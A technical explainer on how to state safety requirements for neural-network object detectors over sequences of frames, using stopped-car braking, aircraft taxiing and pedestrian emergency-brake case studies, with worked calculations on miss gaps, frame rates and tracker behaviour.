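# Safety requirements on learned perception over sequences of frames

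## From single frames to a braking decision

Learned perception is the part of an automated vehicle or aircraft that uses a neural network to turn sensor readings into a list of nearby objects. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers fit to labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. Because there are no written rules to inspect, engineers who want to connect the network to a brake need another way to state what it must do. They use a safety requirement, which sets out how well the network must perform for the whole vehicle to be acceptably safe.

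The sensor delivers many readings each second, and the network processes each one separately. One wrong output usually does little harm because the next reading arrives a fraction of a second later, but a run of wrong outputs about the same object can lead to a collision. A useful requirement must therefore cover sequences of readings as well as the average quality of the outputs.

Three cases from the literature illustrate the problem. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, analysed a car that approaches a stopped car in a small city at up to 40 km/h. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, examined an aircraft taxiing towards a no-entry sign, whose onboard system should alert the crew in time. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built SMIRK, a demonstrator of an emergency brake that responds to pedestrians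 on country roads. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator.

### From sensor to brake

For the stopped car, the chain begins with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It sweeps the scene ten times a second, producing a cloud of points each time. The detector, a network called PointPillars, converts each cloud into boxes labeled as cars, pedestrians or cyclists. A tracker then links the boxes that belong to the same object across sweeps and predicts where the object will be, so that it can keep track of an object that briefly goes undetected. The planner uses the tracker's list of objects to compute a speed and a path. If the list contains a stationary car in the vehicle's way, the planner commands a deceleration and the brakes carry it out.

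A detector error affects braking only through this chain. After a single missed sweep, the stopped car is still on the tracker's list. After enough consecutive misses, the tracker deletes it, the planner computes a speed for an empty road, and the vehicle stops braking or even accelerates. Salay and colleagues call this a braking interruption. It may be harmless, because braking resumes once the car is back on the list, and harder braking can make up for the lost distance. It becomes dangerous when even the hardest braking would no longer stop the vehicle in time. Errors in the stopped car's estimated position or speed could also interrupt braking, but the analysis assumes that whenever the detector reports the car, all other information about it is correct.

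The aircraft has a similar chain, but with a simpler step between the network and the braking controller. A forward-facing video camera supplies the images, and for each image the network outputs whether a no-entry sign is in view. A counting step then takes a block of 12 successive outputs and confirms the sign if enough of them are detections. Pai describes this step as detection confirmation rather than true tracking. The confirmation goes to the braking controller, which sends an alert to the flight warning system. The controller can also brake the aircraft by itself, but Pai's analysis covers only the alert. The pilots also watch for signs and remain the main barrier against entering a closed area.

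SMIRK works in a different order, with tracking before the network. A radar tracks objects in front of the car, and a small program computes the time to collision, which is how long the car and an object would take to meet if both kept their present motion. When that time falls below four seconds, the system passes the most recent camera image to the detector, which returns true or false for a pedestrian. If the output is true, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The system sends the brake signal only after these checks, and in this first version the signal is always for full braking power.

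### Hits, misses and gaps

A frame is one sensor reading together with the detector's output for it. Salay and colleagues write it as a pair (x, y), where x is the reading and y is the set of reported boxes. They write T(x) for the set of boxes a perfect detector would report, and call the frame a misperception whenever y differs from T(x). Both the stopped-car system and SMIRK have a frame rate of ten frames per second.

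Many perception errors do not affect braking. If the detector fails to report a parked car on the far side of the street, the vehicle can still stop safely behind the car in front. Hits and misses therefore refer to a single object. When an object is present, the frame is a hit for that object if the detector reports it and a miss otherwise. The same frame can be a hit for the car ahead and a miss for a cyclist beside it.

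A reported box never fits the object exactly, so engineers have to decide how good a report must be to count as a hit. A common measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the reported and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. It equals 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not touch, and engineers set a threshold in between. Pai requires both a correct box and a correct label, and counts every other output as a miss. A stricter definition of a hit raises the number of misses even when the network is unchanged, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the definition.

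Engineers cannot fix missed detections simply by making the detector report more objects, because it may then also report objects that are not there. Borg and colleagues list two hazards for their pedestrian brake: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still press the brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it.

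An encounter is one approach to one object, from when the system must detect the object until the object no longer matters. In the stopped-car case, the encounter begins at the distance from which comfortable braking would stop the vehicle four metres short of the obstacle. From the top speed of 40 km/h, it lasts about five and a half seconds, or 55 frames. A gap is an unbroken run of missed frames for one object within an encounter. The per-frame miss rate is the share of frames containing a relevant object in which the detector misses that object. Frames without a relevant object are excluded, so driving on empty road does not lower the rate.

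### Two detectors with the same miss rate

The per-frame miss rate does not depend on the order of the misses. Suppose two detectors, A and B, process the same ten frames of a stopped car, and each misses the car in three of them.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | hit | miss | hit | hit | miss | hit | hit | miss | hit | hit |
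| Detector B | hit | hit | hit | miss | miss | miss | hit | hit | hit | hit |

Both detectors have a miss rate of 30 per cent. At ten frames per second, detector A's hits are never more than 0.2 seconds apart. Detector B misses three frames in a row, so its hits in frames 3 and 7 are 0.4 seconds apart. At 40 km/h, the vehicle travels up to 2.2 metres between hits with A and up to 4.4 metres with B.

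The difference is small over ten frames, but it grows with the length of the encounter. At the same miss rate, fifty frames contain 15 misses. The longest interval between hits is 0.2 seconds if the misses are spread evenly, but 1.6 seconds if they are consecutive, long enough for the vehicle to travel almost 18 metres. An engineer cannot tell from the 30 per cent figure which of the two will happen.

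How much the order matters depends on how the system processes the detector's output. Salay and colleagues point out that with a tracker that deletes an object after a run of misses, a number of misses that would be hazardous in one run can be harmless when split into separate groups. The aircraft's counting step ignores order within its block of 12 outputs, so A and B would perform equally well there if all ten frames fell into the same block.

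There are good reasons to expect a strip like Detector B's, with three misses in a row, more often than chance alone would produce it. Three misses can fall among ten frames in 120 ways, and in eight of those the misses are consecutive. If every arrangement were equally likely, a strip like B's would turn up one time in 15.

### A detector without memory

The usual detector is a feedforward network, in which data pass through the layers only from the reading to the output and nothing remains from earlier frames. Pai calls such a network stateless. Once trained, it is also deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. If a camera delivered the same image ten times, the strip would contain either ten hits or ten misses.

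Consecutive frames in traffic are nearly identical. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, a vehicle moves 1.1 metres between frames. A stopped car 30 metres ahead then looks about 4 per cent wider in the next image, with the same paint, the same shape and nearly the same light. Even a deterministic network may give different outputs for the two images, since a small change in the input can sometimes turn a detection into a miss. But whatever made the car hard to detect in the first image is very probably still there in the second. Pai therefore treats the camera's images as a correlated series and concludes that the detector's outputs are not independent.

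Salay and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the object being detected. They consider it reasonable to treat misses as independent for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car will keep missing it. Independence also depends on the cause of the error. In an example about judging the position of an oncoming car, they accept that errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, whereas errors caused by how the car's surface reflects the laser will recur in every frame. Both analyses are based on how detectors and sensors work, and neither includes a measurement of how strongly misses cluster.

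Correlation between frames can greatly change the chance of missing an object several times in a row. With a miss rate of 30 per cent and independent frames, the chance that a detector misses the object in three given consecutive frames is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If the three frames always shared the same outcome, the chance would be 30 per cent. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, and where they fall can differ from one object to another. A miss rate of 5 per cent over a thousand encounters of equal length could mean that the detector misses a few scattered frames in every encounter, or that it misses the object throughout 50 encounters.

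### What a neural network verifier does

Testing a network means running it on some inputs and checking the outputs. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the outputs are correct for every input in a given set. Suppose a network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a car, and a score above 0.5 counts as a detection. An engineer has an image of a stopped car and wants to know whether the network would still detect the car if the light changed a little. The engineer represents this change by adding the same amount, between −0.1 and +0.1, to every pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. This produces an infinite set of images. The engineer gives the verifier the network, this set and the condition that the score must stay above 0.5. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) contains real queries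 of this kind, on changes in brightness and noise.

Many verifiers pass the whole set of images through the network at once, computing for each layer a range that contains every value that can occur there. If the final range for the score runs from 0.62 to 0.90, the property holds for all the images. If it runs from 0.41 to 0.95, the result is inconclusive, because the computed range may be wider than the true one. The program then splits the problem, for instance into darker and brighter images, and tries each part again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (here a particular brightness at which the detection fails) or no answer within the time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that applies the same idea to a small object detector, which outputs 845 candidate boxes for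 each image of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if, under every permitted change to the pixels, at least one box still detects the original object with sufficient confidence. Such a proof covers only one image and its variants, so it does not establish what the detector will output for the next frame.

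## Finding how long a miss may last

How long a detector may miss an object depends on how the vehicle moves, so the calculation starts from speeds, distances and braking rates. Engineers calculate two limits in seconds and then convert them into frames. The deadline is the latest moment at which the system may first detect an object. The longest gap is how long the detector may lose an object the vehicle is already braking for.

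A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. In the stopped-car case, Salay and colleagues give the vehicle a top speed of 11.11 m/s (40 km/h), a comfortable braking rate of 2.01 m/s² and a maximum rate of 2.86 m/s². From top speed, the vehicle needs 30.7 metres to stop comfortably. It should also leave four metres free, so the encounter begins 34.7 metres from the stopped car. Braking at the maximum rate, it needs 21.6 metres to stop.

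If the detector has not reported the car when the encounter begins, the vehicle continues at top speed. After 1.18 seconds it has travelled 13.1 metres and reached the last point where its hardest braking can prevent a collision, so the detector must report the car by then. Once the vehicle is braking, the longest allowable gap in detection is only 0.48 seconds. This limit is shorter mainly because a vehicle that has slowed down may accelerate towards the obstacle if the detector loses it, whereas a vehicle at top speed cannot go any faster.

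### The longest gap for a stopped car

A braking interruption becomes hazardous once the remaining distance falls below v²/(2 × 2.86). Salay and colleagues used this formula and simulations of the driving system to look for the shortest hazardous interruption. The shortest they found lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, with the vehicle accelerating at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² throughout.

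The result can be reproduced by hand:

1. At 19.65 metres from the car, the vehicle has 15.65 metres left to its intended stopping point. Under comfortable braking its speed there is √(2 × 2.01 × 15.65), or 7.9 m/s.
2. In 0.48 seconds of acceleration, the speed rises by 1.4 m/s to about 9.4 m/s. The vehicle travels 4.2 metres, which leaves 15.5 metres.
3. The hardest braking from 9.4 m/s takes 15.4 metres, so the vehicle stops about ten centimetres from the car. After an interruption of 0.49 seconds it would hit the car.

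Before the interruption, the vehicle had 8.7 metres more than the hardest braking required. It used up 4.2 metres of this reserve by driving on and another 4.4 metres because its higher speed increased its stopping distance. If it had held its speed instead of accelerating, the reserve would have lasted 1.09 seconds. The planner's response to a lost object therefore matters as much as the detector. A planner that did not accelerate for about a second after an object vanished would more than double the longest allowable gap, with no change to the network. However, the vehicle would start more slowly whenever the car ahead had really driven away.

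The same calculation at other distances shows how much the result depends on where the interruption begins.

| Distance to the stopped car | Speed under comfortable braking | Longest interruption without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 9.2 m/s | 0.50 s |
| 19.65 m | 7.9 m/s | 0.49 s |
| 15 m | 6.6 m/s | 0.48 s |
| 10 m | 4.9 m/s | 0.50 s |
| 5 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.69 s |

The reserve of distance shrinks as the vehicle approaches, but the speed falls too, so the allowed time hardly changes over most of the approach. The formula alone puts the minimum near 15 metres, not at 19.65. The two results differ by less than a hundredth of a second, too little to change the number of frames.

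A slower approach does not allow a noticeably longer interruption either. A vehicle that arrives at 20 km/h starts to brake only 11.7 metres from the car, because its driving policy requires only a comfortable stop. From there it follows the same curve of speed against distance as the faster vehicle, so the longest allowable interruption is again 0.49 seconds. The braking rate has a larger effect. If the vehicle could brake at 6 m/s², the shortest hazardous interruption would last about 0.84 seconds. On a slippery road, the maximum braking rate might be lower than 2.86 m/s², and the limit would be shorter. Salay and colleagues restrict their case to daytime driving in clear summer weather.

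The limit of 0.48 seconds applies only if braking is interrupted once during the approach. Suppose braking stops for 0.4 seconds at 19.65 metres and then resumes at the maximum rate. The vehicle will avoid the collision with only 1.6 metres to spare. If braking stops again when the speed has fallen to 6 m/s, the vehicle will use up that margin after 0.13 seconds of acceleration. At ten frames per second, two missed frames at that point would be enough to cause a collision, although each interruption is shorter than 0.48 seconds. The requirement must therefore limit how soon one interruption may follow another, as well as how long each may last.

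### The deadline for a no-entry sign

The deadline is the limit that matters for the taxiing aircraft. The alert is meant for a distracted crew that has not noticed the sign, so the calculation assumes that the pilot starts to react only when the alert comes. Pai takes the main figures from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), the case study that introduced the braking system. The system must be able to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft taxies at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 m/s. The pilot takes three seconds to react to an alert, and the aircraft can then brake at up to 6 m/s².

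The calculation works backwards from the sign. The aircraft travels 46.3 metres during the pilot's reaction time and another 19.8 metres while braking. That leaves 18.9 of the 85 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.22 seconds. The network has to process its images and the counting step has to confirm the sign within that time.

Pai sets the block at 12 outputs, based on this time and the detection frequency, the number of outputs per second. He does not state the frequency, but 12 outputs in 1.22 seconds would correspond to about ten per second. At that rate, the block would only just fit. In the worst case, the camera takes an image just before the aircraft comes within 85 metres, so the first useful image arrives almost 0.1 seconds later and the twelfth after almost 1.2 seconds. That leaves about 0.02 seconds for the network, the counting step and the alert.

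The 12-frame window depends heavily on the assumptions behind it:

- **Speed.** At 20 knots the available time would be 4.4 seconds, so the highest permitted taxiing speed has to set the window.
- **Braking.** At 3 m/s², half the assumed rate, reaction and braking together would take 86 metres. The aircraft would pass the sign even if the system raised the alert at once.
- **Reaction.** A pilot who needed a little over 4.2 seconds would also use up all the available distance. Conversely, if the system braked by itself without waiting for the pilot, it would have 4.2 seconds, or 42 outputs at ten per second.

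The calculation also lets the aircraft stop exactly at the sign. With the four-metre margin from the stopped-car case, the window would shrink to 0.96 seconds and nine outputs.

Making the system wait for more detections before it raises an alert suppresses false alerts, but the wait uses up part of the same deadline. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) measured this trade-off for a camera system that looks for other aircraft and reports one only after finding it in a set number of successive frames. With 16 frames the system produced 48 false alarms per hour, and with 31 it produced none but detected aircraft at shorter range. At ten frames per second, 31 frames would last 3.1 seconds, far longer than the taxiing aircraft can wait.

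### From seconds to frames

The engineer converts an allowed interruption into frames by multiplying it by the frame rate and rounding down. For the stopped car, 0.48 seconds at ten frames per second gives 4.8, so braking may stop for at most four frames. Salay and colleagues instead give the shortest hazardous interruption, which is five frames. A requirement that permitted five frames would therefore allow a collision. If a tracker processes the detector's output, the detector may miss more than four frames.

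The rounding depends on which interval the limit describes. Without a tracker, braking stops when the system processes the first missed frame and resumes at the next hit. Four misses in a row therefore interrupt braking for 0.4 seconds, but the hits before and after them are 0.5 seconds apart. If 0.48 seconds were the maximum time between two hits, the detector could miss only three frames in a row.

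How long a given number of missed frames lasts depends on the frame rate. The table applies the 0.48-second limit at four frame rates and shows how long four missed frames would last at each.

| Frames per second | Missed frames that fit into 0.48 s | Duration of four missed frames |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.80 s |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 s |
| 20 | 9 | 0.20 s |
| 30 | 14 | 0.13 s |

If a team moved the detector to a slower computer that ran at five frames per second, the same rule permitting four misses would now allow braking to stop for 0.8 seconds. At 30 frames per second, the rule would reject detectors that are good enough. Similarly, at five outputs per second, the aircraft's window of 12 outputs takes 2.4 seconds to fill, during which the aircraft travels 37 metres, though it has only 18.9 metres available. It is safer to write the requirement in seconds and recalculate the number of frames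 whenever the frame rate changes.

The relevant frame rate is the detector's output rate, which can be much lower than the camera's. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, note that vehicle cameras usually deliver 30 frames per second and argue that a vehicle need not process them all, because consecutive images are so similar. They also processed a drive at five frames per second and compared the detected objects with those found at the full 30. The share of objects detected dropped sharply in two periods, once when the vehicle was steering hard and once when pedestrians were walking nearby. The pedestrians moved so far between processed frames that the intersection over union of their old and new boxes was below 0.5. A low frame rate may therefore be adequate on a quiet road but too low when a miss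 is most dangerous.

Liu and colleagues propose a system that fully processes only the important frames and predicts the objects' positions in the others. These predictions can help the planner, but they do not count as hits, because the detector has not examined the new images. An object that the detector missed in the last processed frame will also be missing from the predictions, unless a tracker has kept it.

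Frames can also be lost unintentionally, for example when the computer is overloaded. Suppose the detector misses a car in four processed frames and the computer drops two more frames between them. Counting only the detector's outputs gives four misses, which is within the limit at ten frames per second, but braking stops for 0.6 seconds. The requirement should therefore count a dropped frame as a miss, or measure the gap from the times when the sensor recorded the frames.

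A constant processing delay reduces the time available before the deadline but does not lengthen an interruption. If every output arrives 0.2 seconds late, an interruption begins and ends 0.2 seconds later, and the aircraft would have ten outputs before the deadline instead of 12. A varying delay can also lengthen an interruption. If the first missed frame takes 0.1 seconds to process and the next hit takes 0.3, four misses interrupt braking for 0.6 seconds instead of 0.4. An engineer should therefore subtract the longest possible delay from the deadline, and the largest possible difference between two delays from the longest allowed gap.

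These corrections can be as large as the limits. Liu and colleagues sent more than 4,800 road images at 30 frames per second to three networks, each on its own graphics card, and combined their outputs. Some parts of the software were still processing outdated images from a queue. A notable share of the delays were 10 to 15 frames, or a third to half a second. In the stopped-car case, a variation of that size could use up nearly all of the 0.48 seconds even if the detector missed no frames.

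### Time limits in aviation standards

Before neural networks entered the discussion, aviation authorities already limited how long a system may be wrong. In satellite navigation, the time-to-alert is the longest time allowed between the start of an excessive error and the warning to the user. *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), a national circular that reproduces standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), includes such a limit for the error in the distance that a receiver measures to a GPS satellite. A major failure occurs when this error exceeds 4.42 times the stated bound on the satellite's accuracy and no alert reaches the receiver's antenna within ten seconds. The probability of such a failure may not exceed 1 in 100,000 per hour.

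The GPS rule combines a size of error, a time limit and a permitted probability of exceeding both. A requirement on a detector similarly needs a definition of a miss, a longest gap and a probability that the detector will exceed it. The GPS rule also specifies that the measurement ends at the receiver's antenna, so any delay inside the aircraft's equipment is added to the ten seconds. A limit on gaps must also specify where it is measured, since 0.48 seconds at the detector's output is a different requirement from 0.48 seconds at the brakes. The comparison is imperfect because the GPS rule allows a large error if a warning arrives in time, whereas a detector that misses a car normally gives no warning.

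Air traffic surveillance, the tracking of aircraft for controllers on the ground, is a precedent for deriving the requirement from the operation. Alford's *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance* describes requirements for systems that support horizontal separations of 3 and 5 nautical miles (about 5.6 and 9.3 kilometres) between aircraft, and how to check compliance. EUROCONTROL's *Consultation* on a draft second edition also ties the requirements to specific surveillance applications. For a road vehicle, the equivalent of this separation is its stopping distance, so a detector that meets the requirement in one vehicle may fail it in another with weaker brakes.

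## How a tracker changes what each frame must deliver

A tracker relaxes the stopped-car limit of four missed frames in a row, because it keeps the car on the planner's list during a short gap. But the detector must report positions accurately enough for the tracker to predict the car's motion, and after a long gap, one detection may not be enough to put the car back on the list.

### From detections to tracks

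A track is the tracker's record of one object, with an estimated position and speed and a count of recent hits or misses. A common design is SORT (Simple Online and Realtime Tracking), which *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) describes along with four other trackers. For each new frame, a tracker of this kind works through six steps:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be by now, assuming that the object has kept its speed.
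2. It matches the detector's boxes to the predicted boxes. SORT uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall pairing between two sets.
3. It updates each matched track by moving the predicted position towards the detected one.
4. It starts a new track for every detection that matches nothing, but confirms that track only after further hits.
5. It lets unmatched tracks coast, which means that they continue on prediction alone.
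6. It deletes any track that has gone unmatched for too many frames.

The confirmation and deletion rules are settings that differ widely between trackers. The tracker in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), an extension of SORT, treats a new track as tentative for its first three frames. It deletes a track when the number of frames since its last match exceeds a set maximum. *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* (2023) gives the corresponding limit in SORT as one frame. The stopped-car tracker drops a car after nine consecutive misses. A gap of three frames would therefore end the track in SORT but would not affect the stopped-car planner.

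### The Kalman filter over a gap

These trackers predict and update with a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter stores an estimate x and a matrix P that describes how uncertain the estimate is. For an object moving along a road, x contains its position and speed. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, wrote the equations for measurements that sometimes fail to arrive. They were thinking of wireless sensor networks, but a missed detection has the same effect, because the filter receives no measurement for that frame. In simplified notation, the two steps are:

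- Predict: x⁻ = Ax and P⁻ = APAᵀ + Q
- Update: x = x⁻ + γK(y − Cx⁻) and P = P⁻ − γKCP⁻

The raised minus marks predicted values. The matrix A describes the motion. At ten frames per second, it adds 0.1 seconds times the speed to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. Q is the uncertainty that unpredictable changes in motion add in each frame. The detector's measurement is y, and C selects the part of x that the detector measures, here the position. The gain K = P⁻Cᵀ(CP⁻Cᵀ + R)⁻¹ determines how far the filter moves its estimate towards the measurement, and R is the measurement's uncertainty. γ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

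When γ is 0, the filter keeps its prediction, and the uncertainty grows with each further prediction. Suppose the position is uncertain by 0.2 metres and the speed by 1 m/s at the last hit, and the two errors are independent. After t seconds, the position uncertainty is √(0.2² + t²) metres, without the contribution of Q. At the ninth missed frame, it is 0.92 metres. Nearly all of this comes from the speed, since an error of 1 m/s adds 0.9 metres in nine frames.

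If the object brakes or accelerates during the gap, the prediction has another error. The table compares the two errors for an object that starts to brake at 2 m/s² just after the last hit.

| Missed frames | Time since the last hit | Error from a wrong speed (1 m/s) | Error from braking (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.10 m | 0.01 m |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.30 m | 0.09 m |
| 6 | 0.6 s | 0.60 m | 0.36 m |
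| 9 | 0.9 s | 0.90 m | 0.81 m |
| 15 | 1.5 s | 1.50 m | 2.25 m |

Speed errors arise easily because the detector reports only positions, and the filter has to infer speed from how they change. If the distance between two successive positions is wrong by ten centimetres, the apparent speed is wrong by 1 m/s. The filter reduces such errors by combining many frames, but a few bad boxes just before a gap can still distort the prediction. *Mesh-SORT* (2023) describes a typical cause. When another object begins to cover the tracked one, the visible part shrinks and the box suddenly changes size. The filter may treat this change as motion and extend it through the whole gap. *Mesh-SORT* therefore stores speeds from earlier frames and uses one of them for the prediction.

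New tracks are especially vulnerable to missed detections. *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* explains that SORT gives a new track a speed of zero because it has not yet observed any motion. If a tracker measures positions relative to the vehicle and does not correct for the vehicle's own motion, a stopped car comes 1.1 metres closer in every frame at 40 km/h. If the detector finds the car once and then misses it three times, the predicted position is 3.3 metres wrong. A newly detected car can therefore survive only a much shorter gap in detections than one the tracker has followed for some time.

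### When the next detection fails to match

At the end of a gap, the tracker must match the new detection to the old object. Suppose it accepts a match only if the predicted and detected boxes have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. For two identical boxes of length L, offset by d along their length, the intersection over union is (L − d)/(L + d), so d can be at most a third of L. A car 4.5 metres long can be up to 1.5 metres from its predicted position, but a pedestrian whose box is 0.6 metres long can be only 0.2 metres away.

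With a speed error of 1 m/s, the car's prediction takes 1.5 seconds to drift to the matching limit, which is longer than the stopped-car tracker would coast. The pedestrian's prediction takes 0.2 seconds, so a single missed frame brings it to the limit. An error of this size is realistic because a person who stops or starts walking during the gap changes speed by about 1 m/s. A deletion rule that suits cars may therefore keep a pedestrian's track coasting after its prediction has drifted too far to be matched.

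If the detection does not match the old track, it starts a new, tentative track, while the old one continues to coast in the wrong place. The planner loses the object altogether if the tracker deletes the old track before confirming the new one.

Accepting worse matches is only a partial solution. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) varied the matching threshold in a tracker that follows people. A strict threshold tended to leave tracks without a detection. When the threshold was loose, the tracker could assign false detections to tracks whose own detections were missing, and performance fell.

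The Kalman filter makes such a false match more damaging after a gap. When the predicted and measured positions are both uncertain by 0.2 metres, the filter moves the track halfway to the detection. After nine missed frames, with the uncertainties assumed earlier, it moves the track 96 per cent of the way. The match also resets the count of missed frames, so the tracker can keep the track in the wrong place for most of another second.

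Even a correct match does not immediately repair the track. *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022) points out that when SORT finds an object again, the estimated direction of motion can still be far from the true one. If another gap follows soon, the prediction starts from this poor estimate. *Observation-Centric SORT* therefore constructs a virtual path between the last detection before the gap and the first one after it, and reruns the filter along it.

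The definition of a hit must account for these effects. If an engineer counts every box with an intersection over union of at least 0.5 as a hit, a car's reported position may be wrong by 1.5 metres. If that error appeared from one frame to the next, the car's speed would seem to change by 15 m/s. A requirement that relies on coasting needs a limit on position errors as well as on misses.

### Average error or gap length

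Sinopoli and colleagues asked how often measurements must arrive to keep the filter's average error finite in the long run. They assumed that each measurement arrives independently with probability λ. In the simplest case, the state is a single number that grows by a factor a in each step. Each miss multiplies the error variance, the average squared error, by a². Since a miss has probability 1 − λ, the average variance stays finite only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1, so the critical arrival rate is 1 − 1/a².

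For a system in which a has magnitude 1.25, the critical arrival rate is 0.36. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated this system at arrival rates of 0.4 and 0.3. The error grew dramatically at 0.3, just below the critical rate.

For a state with several components, a is the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue of A, and the formula gives a lower bound on the critical rate. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line. In a constant-velocity model both eigenvalues are 1, so the bound is zero. The theorem that proves a sharp threshold assumes an unstable system, and eigenvalues of 1 are a borderline case, but a direct argument gives the same answer. The variance grows roughly with the square or cube of the gap's length, while the probability of a gap is multiplied by 1 − λ with each additional frame, which eventually outweighs the growth for any λ above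 zero. Park and Sahai derived a matching result in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* for measurements at slightly randomised times. Their critical probability of losing a measurement is 1/a², which equals 1 in a constant-velocity model.

A finite average error is a weak guarantee for a vehicle. A detector that finds the car in one frame out of ten would meet the condition, but it would miss nine frames between hits on average, so the stopped-car tracker would drop the car repeatedly. The theorem also concerns the long run, whereas the encounter lasts 55 frames and one long gap can decide its outcome. The limit that matters is therefore on the length of the gap rather than the average error. Misses that cluster make long gaps more likely. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, analysed losses that follow a Markov process, in which one loss can make the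 next more probable, and studied how likely very large errors are.

Experiments on trackers also tend to measure average performance. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* randomly deleted 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the detections from each camera, and tracking performance declined gradually. *TrackFish3D* (2026) dropped detections independently and found that its tracker for schooling fish coped with moderate noise, but more noise produced more gaps that interrupted the tracks. Even if half of all detections disappear at random, the chance that nine given consecutive frames are all empty is only 1 in 512. Such tests are therefore a weak test of a rule that deletes tracks after nine misses.

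The usual score, multiple-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), also hides long gaps because, like the per-frame miss rate, it does not depend on the order of the misses. MOTA adds up misses, false detections and mismatched identities, divides the sum by the number of true objects over all frames, and subtracts the result from 1. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, distinguishes an object missed at one moment from an object missed throughout a video. The braking hazard lies between these categories, since the vehicle can collide after losing the car for half a second.

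Studies of complete trackers nevertheless show that many detector errors reach the tracker's output. *EMT* (2025) ran two trackers on driving videos with different detectors. Further training on those videos cut the detector's misses from 85,447 to 36,469, although the share of its vehicle detections that were correct fell from 90.14 to 85.53 per cent. Tracking improved considerably but remained worse than with hand-labelled boxes. With the original detector, the trackers often started new tracks instead of continuing old ones. In *FFBL-Coop* (2026), a system that tracks cars using data from several observers, missed objects outnumbered false objects and identity switches combined on both datasets.

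### The count of 14 misses

For the stopped car, Salay and colleagues added the nine misses in the deletion rule to the five frames of the shortest hazardous interruption, and concluded that the detector must miss the car at least 14 times to cause a collision. The tracker thus raises the number of consecutive misses the vehicle can survive from four to 13.

It also makes repeated interruptions less likely, because each one now requires nine additional misses. Two interruptions of four and two frames, which could together cause a collision, would now take 13 and 11 misses, or 24 of the encounter's 55 frames.

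Salay and colleagues define the hazardous pattern as any 14 misses in the encounter, whether or not they are consecutive. This definition is cautious because it includes many harmless sequences, such as two separate groups of nine misses. But they also claim that fewer than 14 misses cannot cause a collision. That claim depends on how the tracker restores a lost car, and the paper states a deletion rule but no confirmation rule.

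In a constructed case, the tracker needs two consecutive hits to restart a track. The detector misses the car nine times, and the tracker deletes its track. The next five frames are hit, miss, hit, miss, hit. No two hits are consecutive, so the car stays off the planner's list for all five frames. The interruption is long enough to be hazardous, although the detector has missed the car only 11 times.

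Stricter confirmation rules reduce the number further. The table shows the fewest misses that keep the car off the list for five frames after deletion, if every miss resets the tracker's hit count to zero.

| Consecutive hits needed | The five frames after the first nine misses | Total misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | miss, miss, miss, miss, miss | 14 |
| 2 | hit, miss, hit, miss, hit | 11 |
| 3 | hit, hit, miss, hit, hit | 10 |
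| 6 | hit, hit, hit, hit, hit | 9 |

The count of 14 is right if a single hit restores the car. With a two-hit rule, even the example of two groups of nine misses can become hazardous. If only one hit separates the groups, the tracker does not confirm the car, which stays off the list for at least ten frames.

Detections and misses could plausibly alternate when a car is just at the limit of what the detector can recognise. As the car approaches, its detection score may rise above the threshold in one frame and fall below it in the next. A tracker could reduce the problem by remembering a deleted track for a short time and restoring it after one detection near the predicted position.

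The moment of deletion can also change the count by one. If the tracker removes the car while processing the ninth miss, the planner already lacks the car in that frame, so 13 consecutive misses are enough to leave the planner without the car for five frames. Salay and colleagues assume in their sum that the interruption begins one frame later.

The sum also assumes that the tracker is already tracking the car. If a stopped car first comes into view at the start of the encounter, perhaps around a bend, the tracker has no track to coast. The vehicle must then receive the first report within 1.18 seconds, which contains at most 12 frames. Twelve misses at the start would therefore cause a collision, even if one hit were enough to confirm the car.

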